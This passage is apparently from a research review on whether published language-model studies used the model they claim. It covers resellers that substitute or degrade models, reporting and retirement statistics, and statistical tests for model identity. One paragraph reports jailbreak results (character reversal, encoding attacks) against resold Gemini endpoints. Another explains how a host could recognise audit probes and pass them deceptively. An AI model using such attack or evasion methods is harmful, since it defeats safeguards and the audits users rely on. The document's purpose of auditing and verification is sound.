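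#### The right fingerprint with the wrong behaviour

The largest difference in scores came from endpoints that passed the identity test. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash were identified as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they averaged 36.95% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, compared with 83.82% for the official version. On a legal reasoning test, they scored 40 to 43 points lower than the official version.

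According to the paper, the resellers most likely used the real model but reduced or disabled its reasoning to save money. Cut-off inputs or other wrong settings could also be responsible. All three endpoints agreed with the official service on nearly the same share of MedQA questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%. This suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier, but nobody has established one.

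Tests of harmful requests gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues disguised the requests in several ways and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers when the attack reversed the characters in each sentence. Under an attack that encoded the text, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 officially and 0.04 through reseller A, a tiny difference that could be noise. The drop for Gemini is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

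The resold Gemini may have scored lower on harmfulness because it was less capable, not because it was more cautious. A model has to decode reversed text before it can obey it, and an endpoint that fails half of a medical exam may fail at this too. Counting refusals separately from confused answers would help distinguish caution from inability. A paper that relied on one of these endpoints and reported only the average score would have made Gemini look safer than the version Google was selling.

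## How often research is exposed, and how often results are wrong

The 187 papers that contain the addresses of resold services are exposed to a wrong model, but nobody knows how many of them are wrong. A finding is distorted only if the paper relied on an unverified artifact, the artifact had a fault, and the fault changed the finding. The share of papers with a distorted finding is therefore

share distorted = share exposed × share of exposed papers with a fault × share of those whose finding the fault changes

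If 60% of papers were exposed, 5% of those had a fault, and 20% of the faults changed a finding, 0.6% of all papers would be distorted. This estimate depends heavily on the last two rates. Lowering them to 2% and 5% gives 0.06%, while raising them to 20% and 50% gives 6%.

Researchers have measured exposure fairly well in some fields and faults in a few services. They have hardly measured distortion at all.

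Nobody appears to have published an audit that samples alignment papers, checks which models they actually used and re-runs the doubtful ones. The closest is a pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), in which one person coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an outside check of its main claim, such as a replication by another group. Ten papers are too few to estimate a rate. Even if a quarter of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. The figures below therefore come from other fields.

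### How papers report their models

The largest study covers research on language processing. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to list every model run since 2018 in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. They checked 100 papers by hand, and the list was right for 94.6% of the models. They found that 20,575 of the papers used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

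Three other studies examined software engineering papers that use language models. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) covered papers from three leading conferences. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) examined a wider set for obstacles to reproduction. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Aleti and colleagues, 2025) covered three years of one conference, ICSE.

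| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 56,359 mentions of closed models | Gives an exact snapshot | 14.0% |
| Korn and colleagues | 286 papers | Gives the exact model version | 16.4% |
| Siddiq and colleagues | 640 papers | Missing or unclear version of a model, dataset or software package | 32.2% |
| Williams and colleagues | 177 papers | Reports generation settings, such as temperature | 50.3% |

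The 14.0% is a share of mentions, so a paper that compares ten models counts for more than a paper that uses one. Another 57.7% of mentions gave a family name, such as "GPT-4", that Dong and colleagues could link to official retirement dates. They could not link the rest to any dated version, often because the paper gave only a product name, such as "ChatGPT".

The figures in the second and third rows probably differ because the studies used different standards. Korn and colleagues accepted only a dated snapshot or its equivalent, and found that 83.6% of papers lacked an exact version. Siddiq and colleagues seem to have been more lenient about model names, and found a versioning problem in only 32.2% of papers, even though they also counted datasets and packages. Their figure reached 40.8% for papers from 2025, but part of that rise may come from the sample, because the recent papers are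 mostly from three conferences and the older ones from a wider mix.

Conferences award badges to papers whose code and data are available or have passed a review, but 17 of the 34 badged papers from 2025 in Siddiq and colleagues' sample still had a versioning problem.

A paper that doesn't state its model version is exposed, but its results aren't necessarily wrong. The researchers may have used exactly the model they intended and only left out the date. But a reader who later learns of a bad snapshot, or of a serving bug like the ones that affected Claude in 2025, can't tell whether the paper is affected.

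### Retired models

Many published experiments can no longer be repeated in full because a model they used is gone. By June 2026, 71.6% of the closed-model papers in Dong and colleagues' sample had used at least one model version that its provider had since deprecated, meaning the provider had announced its withdrawal. For 34.3%, the provider had already shut down at least one version.

These shares overstate how much work can no longer be repeated at all, because many papers test several models. In 1,348 papers (6.6%), every closed model tested had been shut down. The figures are probably already out of date, though. OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to retire on 23 October 2026, and thousands of the papers used one or the other.

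In medicine, the delay before publication takes up much of the time a model is available. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 3,715 cases (41.6%), the model's retirement date fell before publication or within two years after it, including 256 cases (2.9%) in which the model was retired before the paper appeared. The median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was affected more than most models, with 57 of the 172 papers that mentioned it appearing after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

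Wolfrath and colleagues excluded names such as "ChatGPT" that don't identify a version, so their sample leaves out the papers with the vaguest reporting. They also read only abstracts, and some papers may give a more exact name in the main text.

Hosted open models can disappear even faster. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight of them through one commercial service and found that four were no longer available there ten weeks later. The published weights remain available after a host drops a model, but nobody can recreate the host's set-up unless the host disclosed it.

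### The claim that none of 85 studies could be reproduced

Dong and colleagues write that none of 85 studies relying on OpenAI models could be fully reproduced. They cite *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025), but that paper reports quite different figures.

| Stage | Studies |
|---|---|
| Examined | 85 |
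| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
| Seemed to offer complete code and data | 18 |
| Ran | 5 |
| Reproduced fully | 0 |
| Reproduced partly | 2 |
| Did not reproduce | 3 |

The result is therefore zero out of five, rather than zero out of 85. Angermeir and colleagues excluded 16 of the 85 for not using OpenAI models.

Most of the obstacles were unrelated to language models. Among the 18 studies that seemed complete, six had missing files, six had conflicts between software versions, and five had errors in their code. Retired models affected at least four of the studies.

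Two of the five studies that ran show how hard it is to interpret a failed reproduction. One reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs correctly, but Angermeir and colleagues got between 45.6% and 55.3%. The paper did not specify a snapshot of GPT-4, so they used the one from June 2023. The gap could come from that choice or from something else in the set-up.

The other study proposed a prompting method that beat a simpler one at summarising code. In the re-run, the proposed method did worse than the simpler one for Python and PHP. This reverses a conclusion, but the original result may still have been right for whichever version of GPT-3.5 Turbo the study used.

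Failed reproductions are also common where nobody suspects the model. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) tried 100 packages of code and data from ICSE papers and fully reproduced the results of 14. In *PaperDoctor* (2026), an automated system re-ran experiments from prominent papers at the machine-learning conference ICML. Of 167 planned re-runs, 132 ran successfully, and 19 of those (14.4%) matched the published number. If most re-runs fail for reasons unrelated to the checkpoint, a failure is weak evidence that the checkpoint was wrong.

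### Resold access and OpenRouter

Zhang and colleagues provide the only direct estimate of how many papers use resold access. They began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. They identified 92 projects that called a language model over the internet, and 21 of these (22.8%) used a reseller. They then searched GitHub for the resellers' addresses, added any new ones they found and repeated the search. This brought the total to 187 papers, which can't be turned into a rate because it has no denominator.

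The 22.8% may be much too high, because 92 is surprisingly low. Dong and colleagues found that 62% of papers at ACL and two similar conferences used a closed model in 2024. At that rate, about 620 of the 1,005 ACL papers with code would have used one, even without counting ICLR. Code that calls an official service often omits the address because the software uses it by default, but code that calls a reseller has to include the reseller's address. If Zhang and colleagues' search missed many official users for this reason, the true share could be nearer 3%.

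In July 2026, a researcher on an AI safety fellowship reported that 31 of 32 influential safety codebases (97%) made unsafe use of OpenRouter, the router that had sent Jose's DeepSeek R1 requests to Targon. The count came from Claude, which examined 35 codebases that mentioned OpenRouter and found that 32 used it for published results. Claude judged all of those except nostalgebraist's to be open to some form of corruption. A typical reason was that the code let OpenRouter choose the host.

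One critic agreed with the advice to specify a host but objected strongly to the number, because the sample counted MathArena, a mathematics benchmark, as a safety codebase and readers had only Claude's own output as evidence. The critic also disputed a companion audit in which Claude marked Anthropic down for offering no written guarantee that a dated model's weights stay fixed, although Anthropic states in its documentation that they do.

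The author moved the count to a footnote, relabelled the sample as "AI and AI Safety" codebases, and added that the numbers were spot-checked but not thoroughly reviewed. The critic thought the revised version was much better.

The count is decent evidence that people who use OpenRouter often let it choose the host. It does not show how many safety papers use OpenRouter, because the sample included only codebases that mention it. It also measures only exposure, and the author acknowledged that determining whether any finding was affected would require detailed knowledge of each project.

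### Faults and changed conclusions

Evidence on faults comes mainly from tests of services. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of 24 resold endpoints (45.8%) matched the wrong model, and another test flagged 11 of 31 endpoints for Llama models. Multiplying the 45.8% by the 22.8% of projects that used resellers, which gives about 10%, does not reliably estimate how many projects used a wrong model. Zhang and colleagues tested eight popular models from three popular resellers in late 2025. The papers had used a wider range of services, mostly a year or two earlier, and resellers often change their suppliers.

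Errors also occur in the records that accompany downloadable models. In *RECLAIM* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce claims from machine-learning papers. For seven papers, a setting in the released model card or configuration file differed from the one in the paper. Either record could be wrong, and the disagreement alone doesn't show that the paper's conclusion is false.

A paper that uses several models has more chances of including a faulty one. If each model has an independent probability f of a fault, a paper with k models has at least one faulty model with probability

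1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

In Dong and colleagues' sample, papers that used open models used a median of three. With f = 2%, the probability that at least one of three models has the fault is about 5.9%. The fault may matter less in such a paper, though, because the other models can still support the conclusion.

Nobody has measured how often a fault changes a finding. Zhang and colleagues chose not to re-run earlier studies, partly because the services were unstable and partly to keep the affected researchers anonymous. They calculated the cost of redoing 30% of the 187 papers, but the 30% was an illustration, not an estimate of how many were wrong.

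At least two alignment findings are known to have changed: Janus's explanation of mode collapse and several of Jose's claims about illegible reasoning. Both errors were found because someone with unusual knowledge of the model raised a doubt. Mistakes that produce plausible results would rarely prompt such doubts, so the number of known cases is a minimum and can't be used to calculate how often results are wrong.

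### How far other fields predict alignment research

Of the findings from language processing, those on reporting habits probably apply best to alignment research. Alignment researchers use many of the same models and services, publish at some of the same conferences and face similar page limits. Only about one in seven mentions of a model in language processing gives the exact snapshot, so it would be surprising if most alignment papers did.

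The figure for resold access is a poor guide to exposure in alignment research. Zhang and colleagues found papers whose authors mostly work in places such as China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access. A safety group in London or San Francisco has little reason to use a reseller, though it may well use OpenRouter. Researchers inside AI companies may have direct access to the weights, which removes some exposures but makes their results harder for others to check.

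Alignment research is probably more exposed to faulty files than medical research is. Papers on interpretability and safety training often need an intermediate checkpoint, such as step 13,000 of a training run, or a copy of Llama with its refusals removed, while few medical papers do. The surveys of closed models do not cover these risks.

Distortion is the hardest to predict from other fields. Software engineering papers mostly measure whether code works, and a small change in a model may hardly affect that. Refusal rates, rare deceptive answers and internal activations can be more sensitive, so the same fault could change more conclusions. But many safety papers claim only that a behaviour can occur in some model, and that claim would still hold if the model were mislabelled.

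### The missing audit

An audit could estimate all three shares if it started from a random sample of alignment work. The sample should draw on preprints, company reports and research posts as well as conference papers, which alone would have missed Janus's post. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes at least 30 papers, divided among RLHF, safety evaluation, interpretability and robustness. That is enough to study reporting habits but not rare errors. If 1% of papers were distorted, a sample of 30 would have about a 26% chance of including at least one of them, compared with about 95% for a sample of 300.

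Keyword searches miss relevant papers, and Williams and colleagues show how to estimate the number missed. They read 80 of the 388 papers their search had excluded and found three that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 15 in total.

The auditors should then read the code and logs as well as the paper. One study that Angermeir and colleagues re-ran specified a model version in its paper but not in its code.

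| What to extract | Exposure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Repository name and revision | An unofficial copy, or a branch that has moved |
| Tokenizer, chat template and system prompt | Text in a format the model was not trained on |
| Address that receives the requests | A router or a reseller |
| Choice of host, and whether others may answer | A changing mix of hosts |
| Model name and date of each run | An alias, or a known serving bug |
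| Precision and software versions | A change in the model's calculations |

An AI system could do much of this reading, but people would need to check a random sample of its answers and publish the error rate. Dong and colleagues did this, but the OpenRouter count did not.

For each exposed paper, the auditors would compare the artifact with a trusted reference. If the two are identical, the paper has no fault of this kind. If they differ, the auditors would run the experiment once with each, using the same code and hardware. They would compare the two runs with each other, not with the published number, so that missing files and software conflicts don't count as model faults.

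Before the re-runs, they should write down each paper's main claims and what result would overturn them. Sarkar's audit of their own study is a useful model. It checked seven claims and assumptions separately, and only one remained strongly supported. The claim about which model was least consistent survived, but the claim about which was most consistent did not, a difference that a single verdict on the whole paper would have hidden.

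The auditors also need to know how often a conclusion changes by chance, which they could measure by repeating some experiments without changing the artifact. In one of Angermeir and colleagues' re-runs, a model's precision at finding security flaws ranged from 50% to 82.35% over 30 repetitions of the same test.

Suppose that 180 of 300 papers are exposed. For 150 of these, the artifact matches the reference. Another 12 have a fault, and re-runs overturn the main claim in three of them. The last 18 used models or hosts that no longer exist. The auditors could report that between 1% (3 of 300) and 7% (21 of 300) of the sampled papers were distorted, depending on how many of the 18 were wrong. Most of that uncertainty comes from retired services, so an audit begun soon would give a narrower range than one begun in two years.

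Re-running the experiments in the 12 faulty papers and 30 controls would be affordable, at about $86,000 to $105,000. This estimate uses Zhang and colleagues' assumption that each paper takes 40 hours of work at $50 an hour and $50 to $500 in model fees. Experiments that train large models would cost more, and finding and reading the 300 papers would add to the total.

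## Tests for whether two models are the same

An auditor who has the files for both a paper's model and a trusted reference can easily check whether the two match. If the paper's model runs on someone else's machines, the auditor has only its answers, which vary even when nothing has changed, so the comparison has to be statistical. The power of such a test is the chance that it flags a real difference, and its false alarm rate is the chance that it flags a model that matches.

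### Comparing files and weights

An auditor with both models' weight files can start by comparing the files' hashes. If the hashes differ, comparing the weights one by one shows whether only the file format differs. If the weights differ too, cosine similarity and L2 distance measure how far apart they are, as in Li's comparison of the Pythia models.

Cosine similarity can be high for models that behave differently and low for models that compute the same function. For example, a small network that computes 2r(3x) − r(x), where r replaces negative numbers with zero, has weights (3, 1, 2, −1). Doubling all the weights makes every output four times as large, but the cosine similarity to the original is still 1 because the measure ignores the length of the weight vector. Swapping the original network's two internal units gives (1, 3, −1, 2), which computes the same function but has a cosine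 similarity to the original of only 2/15, or about 0.13. L2 distance would detect the doubling, but it would also be nonzero for the swapped network.

Real models can also change their behaviour after a very small change in weights. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report that one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved a small Qwen model by an L2 distance of 0.000013. Their test of output probabilities can detect a single such step. A cosine similarity near 1 is therefore good evidence that two models share a history but weak evidence that they behave alike.

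### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a service's answers with a reference copy's answers to the same prompts. Their test needs a kernel, a rule that scores how similar two texts are. The one that worked best counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares similarity within each set of answers with similarity between the sets:

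MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here k is the kernel, p and p′ are two reference answers, q and q′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average. If one model produced both sets, the three averages should be about equal and the MMD about zero.

Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "cat", "cat" and "can", and the service answers with "cot", "cot" and "dot". Let k be the share of positions where two answers match, so "cat" and "can" score 2/3.

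| Pairs | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Within the reference answers | 1, 2/3, 2/3 | 7/9 |
| Within the service's answers | 1, 2/3, 2/3 | 7/9 |
| Between the two sets | 2/3 four times, 1/3 four times, 0 once | 4/9 |

The MMD is 7/9 + 7/9 − 8/9, or about 0.67. A permutation test checks whether chance could explain a value this large. It recalculates the MMD for each of the 20 ways to choose three of the six pooled answers as the reference. The real grouping and its mirror image give 0.67, and the other 18 give −0.07 (an estimate can fall slightly below zero). The p-value is the share of groupings with an MMD at least as large as the real one, which is 2/20, or 0.1.

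A permutation test pools the answers from both models and counts how many ways of dividing them into two groups separate them at least as well as the actual grouping. With three answers from each model, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10, so it misses the usual cutoff of 0.05 even when no other grouping separates the answers better. With four answers from each, the p-value can be as low as 2/70, or about 0.03. Larger tests have too many groupings to check them all, so a computer checks a random sample.

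In simulations with five Llama and Mistral models, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. Power varied widely. The test flagged a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B every time but an 8-bit copy only 8% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate of about 5%.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and all of Together AI's passed. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, so passing did not show that a host ran the model at full precision. The paper discloses that Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the newest audit, from October 2026, used a different method.

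#### One answer per prompt

A host could notice someone asking the same question ten times, because that pattern is unusual. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the service only once and generate 100 answers to the same prompt on their own copy of the model. They score each answer by how far down its tokens tend to fall in the local model's list of likely tokens. If the service's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.37.

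If the models are the same, the ranks from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

where n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest rank. Four evenly spaced ranks (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give 0.02, while four ranks of 0.9 give 0.97.

The rank test detected 4-bit copies of three small models better than the MMD test did when both used 100 requests. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. The rank test was also less sensitive to formatting. The MMD test flagged a Mistral model every time because one host left out the space at the start of each answer. The MMD kernel compares texts position by position, so one missing character shifts everything after it. With the space restored, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

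### Checking each token against a reference

The MMD and rank tests need many answers because a model can give many acceptable answers to the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this variation by fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices.

Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the host and the auditor use the same seed, they add the same noise. The auditor can then run a finished answer through a reference copy of the model in one pass and see which token that copy would have chosen at each position.

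Suppose the reference's totals are 2.5 for "no", 2.3 for "yes" and −0.3 for "maybe". If the host returned "no", the tokens match. If it returned "yes", the gap is 0.2, which rounding differences between two machines might explain. If it returned "maybe", the gap is 2.8, which is almost certainly too large for rounding differences to explain. The test averages these gaps over many tokens, capping any that are very large.

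When the host runs the model correctly, more than 98% of tokens match. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish 4-bit copies from correct ones almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens, and some went undetected. For one Qwen model, the standard version of the test could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the auditors accepted answers from several types of GPU as correct.

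Most hosts don't offer a shared seed in the form the test needs, but the test works without one at temperature zero because there is no random choice. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues ran the temperature-zero test on five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's were close to an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference, so their weights may have been correct.

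### Identifying a model by its answers

Fingerprinting asks which known model a service most resembles, so it can be used on closed models. Zhang and colleagues used it to test resellers. The newest version needs only one-word answers to questions such as "Name a smell". Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, and scores a new set of answers under each model by adding up

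log((n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V))

Here n is how often the model gave that answer before, N is how many times it answered the question, and V is roughly the number of different answers recorded. Suppose V is 20, and one model said "petrichor" in 6 of 8 earlier samples while another said it in none of 8. The estimated probability that the next answer is "petrichor" is 6.1/10, or 0.61, for the first model and 0.1/10, or 0.01, for the second. With forty answers, the test identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. Adding a short system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

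In October 2026, Parikh used the method to test 96 endpoints for 13 open models on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the advertised model. The audit cost $7.20. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick matched Google's Gemma 4. Its responses also identified the model as Gemma 4, and its billed token counts matched Gemma's tokenizer, so a substitution is nearly certain. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 seemed to be running the right model with reasoning turned off. The other two mismatches, one of them on Mistral's own service, remain unexplained.

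A separate comparison found that 22 of the 96 endpoints (23%), including the four mismatches, gave different answers from other hosts of the same model. In 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints (35%) had failed when Gao and colleagues compared them with Meta's weights. The lower rate doesn't show that hosting has improved, because Parikh compared hosts with each other, which would miss a fault that most hosts shared.

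Fingerprinting also has limits. A model missing from the catalogue will still have a closest match in it. *KBF* (2026), which tests models with questions at the limits of their knowledge, tried all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models and missed 13, all of them upgrades. Resemblance is also weak evidence of ancestry. Writer's Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match in Parikh's catalogue, but that doesn't prove that Writer built Palmyra from Qwen.

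### Testing ancestry through the order of training data

Stronger evidence of ancestry is available if the developer has published the order of the training data. Language models tend to retain text from late in training better than earlier text. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) based a test on this tendency in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. They named it after the palimpsest, a reused manuscript on which older writing remains faintly visible.

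1. Take a random sample of passages from model A's training data and note when A saw each one.
2. Measure how probable model B finds each passage.
3. Subtract the same measurement from an unrelated model, because some passages are easier to predict than others.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the result and the order in which A saw the passages.

If A's developer shuffled the data, the order of the passages is independent of their content. A model unrelated to A should then show no correlation, apart from chance, even if it trained on the same documents. This gives the test an exact false alarm rate, which most of the other methods lack. The correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, but the standard error with a million passages is about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is about 10 standard errors from zero.

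The researchers tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower. The three weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting their original training text.

The method also raised the doubt about Pythia's 2.8B training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the deduplicated 2.8B model's memorization followed the order of the standard Pile, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Their result, published in 2025 before Li's post, fits Li's description of the problem that prompted the retraining experiments. The 2024 study that excluded the 2.8B models had not shown which text they were trained on.

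This is stronger evidence than Li's retraining. EleutherAI shuffled the two versions of the Pile separately, so their shared documents can't explain the correlation. The test leaves little doubt that the model trained on the standard Pile, but it can't by itself rule out that the model also did some training on the deduplicated version.

The test used only about 100,000 tokens for Pythia's descendants but needed about 5 million for OLMo's. Most developers don't publish their training data, let alone its order, so outsiders can't use this test to settle a case like Palmyra's.

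### Detecting changes over time

A researcher who only wants to know whether a service has changed can compare its current answers with its earlier ones. This also works for closed models, and recent methods have made it very cheap.

The log-probability method of Chauvin and colleagues sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. It then uses a permutation test to compare each token's average between two periods. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. The method needs these probabilities, but only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach reported them.

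Researchers monitored 189 endpoints over more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the causes of these detections are unknown.

The same group later developed a test that does not need probabilities, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. At temperature zero, a service should in theory always choose the most likely token, but small numerical differences make it alternate between the two. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the service then always gives the same answer.

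Each check uses five border inputs, with three samples of each. If an unchanged model chooses between two tokens with equal probability, all three samples will agree 25% of the time, so one input isn't enough. The chance that this happens on all five inputs is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the best earlier test that used only text. In a 23-day trial, it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that the company had made one of these changes by redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

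### What a pass or a failure proves

The table compares the tests by the access they need, their cost, what can cause a false alarm, and what a pass supports.

| Test | Access needed | Cost | Possible false alarm | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Both files | Almost nothing | Same weights in another format | The files are identical |
| Cosine or L2 | Both sets of weights | Loading both models | Reordered internal units | The weights are close |
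| MMD | Answers from the service and a reference | Under $1 in 2024 | A missing space or an added system prompt | No large difference on these prompts |
| Rank | Answers, and a local copy of the model | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers | An added system prompt | No large difference on these prompts |
| DiFR | Answers, a local copy, and a shared seed or temperature zero | One local pass over the answers | Different hardware or an older template | Nearly every token fits the reference |
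| One-word fingerprint | Answers, and a catalogue of models | Under 10 cents an endpoint | An added prompt or changed reasoning setting | The named model is the closest in the catalogue |
| Training order | Probabilities, and the order of the training data | 100,000 tokens or more | Chance, at a rate the tester sets | Little, because the test can miss a real link |
| Log-probability tracking | Reported probabilities | About $0.14 a year | A harmless change of hardware | No detected change in the first token |
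| Border inputs | Answers | About $2 a year | A harmless change of hardware | No detected change on a few sensitive prompts |

A failed test is evidence of a mismatch, but the mismatch may have no effect on the finding. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between MMD and differences in programming accuracy, and some endpoints with very different text had similar scores. Parikh, reporting on an audit method called AgentProv, says that a system prompt added by the host makes the MMD test reject the correct model 67% of the time and the rank test 53% of the time.

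Making the tests more tolerant makes them less sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated both tests to accept common temperatures, repetition penalties and a default system prompt. With 200 requests, neither could detect an endpoint that sent 10% of its traffic to another model. The company's own test allows for an overall shift in the answers, then counts individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but in one setting it never detected an older Qwen release. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% at 26 endpoints that the company had judged honest.

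That tolerance is reasonable for a customer checking whether the host is cheating, but wrong for a study of refusals, because a system prompt alone can change refusals greatly, as it did for Llama 2. General-purpose tests are better at finding a mismatch than at judging how much it matters, which requires measuring the study's own outcome on both copies.

Passing a test is evidence only about the prompts and period that the test sampled. In 2024, Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on programming and general instructions. Rare faults are especially easy to miss. Anthropic's routing bug at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a test of 250 requests would have included two faulty ones on average, and none about 13% of the time. Running the test alongside the experiment, with the experiment's own prompts, covers the right task and period but can still miss rare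 faults.

A provider could also recognise a test and answer it with the correct model. A test that sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to spot, as is one that uses 96 published one-word questions. A host could pass DiFR's simplest version by running the correct model only for requests at temperature zero. The rank test's ordinary prompts are harder to recognise, but Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider who knew how it worked. Providers can also block tests unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which blocked one-token checks by that route. Nothing suggests that monitoring was the reason.

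For open models, the best protection against a host that treats tests differently is to test the answers the experiment itself produced. A researcher who saved them can score them later on a reference copy of the model, which leaves no separate test traffic for the host to detect. Researchers who use a closed model have no such copy and can only mix monitoring questions in with their ordinary requests. Deliberate evasion is a more realistic worry with resellers than with large providers. The documented faults of large providers have mostly been mistakes, and a provider has no reason to hide a fault it doesn't know about.

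## Hashes, fixed revisions, model cards and registries

Statistical tests are needed partly because records are missing. If a researcher has recorded exactly which files ran, on whose machines and when, an auditor can often look up the answer instead of estimating it. But the usual kinds of records differ greatly in which faults they reveal.

### Fixed commits and hashes

A researcher who requests a model by its full commit identifier gets the same files every time. Doing so would have protected anyone who used the decapoda-research LLaMA in the week its uploader replaced the weights, or Pythia in the spring of 2023, when EleutherAI released retrained models under the existing names.

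Pinning a commit also preserves its mistakes. Someone who pinned an early commit of Llama 3 kept a tokenizer that failed to add the beginning-of-sequence token, and never received the fix. A sensible compromise is to pin the commit during the study, then read the repository's later commits before publishing. If the owner has fixed something that matters, the researcher can rerun part of the experiment on the new commit and report both results.

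Owners rarely mark stable versions, so the commit is usually the most exact identifier available. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 50,000 models on Hugging Face. It analyses over 200,000 commits but only about 1,200 releases, which are versions an owner has marked for others to use.

A commit is no help if the repository disappears. Of the 52,227 repositories that Ajibode and colleagues examined, 95 (0.2%) had become inaccessible by the end of the study. Nobody can repeat an experiment on one of those models unless someone kept the files.

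Comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical, but not whether either is correct, so researchers need to decide in advance which hashes should match. An exact mirror should have the same hashes as the developer's files, while checkpoints from two steps of a training run should have different ones. The corrupted Pythia checkpoints were discovered because they broke the second rule.

The same check works on prompts. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, examined an experiment in which AI models were meant to write reports on chest X-rays under two prompts, A and B, but all 60 requests to Claude had used a third prompt, C. If the program had hashed each prompt when sending it, identical hashes for the two conditions would have exposed the mistake. Kozłowski withdrew the original claims about the models' performance and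 the effect of the prompts because the experiment had not made the intended comparison and later analysis could not recover it.

### A manifest and its checks

A manifest is a file that lists everything an experiment ran on. The second column below comes from Dong and colleagues' published record of using Google's Gemma 4 to read papers for their survey. The third column lists what someone checking the work would still need.

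| Field | What the record contains | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | google/gemma-4-31B-it | – |
| Commit | 518276fb130d | The other 28 characters |
| Weights | 16-bit precision | The hash of every file the program loaded |
| Tokenizer | No separate entry | File hashes, and the token numbers for a test sentence |
| Chat template | No separate entry | Its hash, and one complete prompt as token numbers |
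| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 4,096 output tokens, otherwise the program's defaults | The values of those defaults |
| Software | vLLM 0.23.0, Transformers 5.12.1 | The commit of the experiment's own code |
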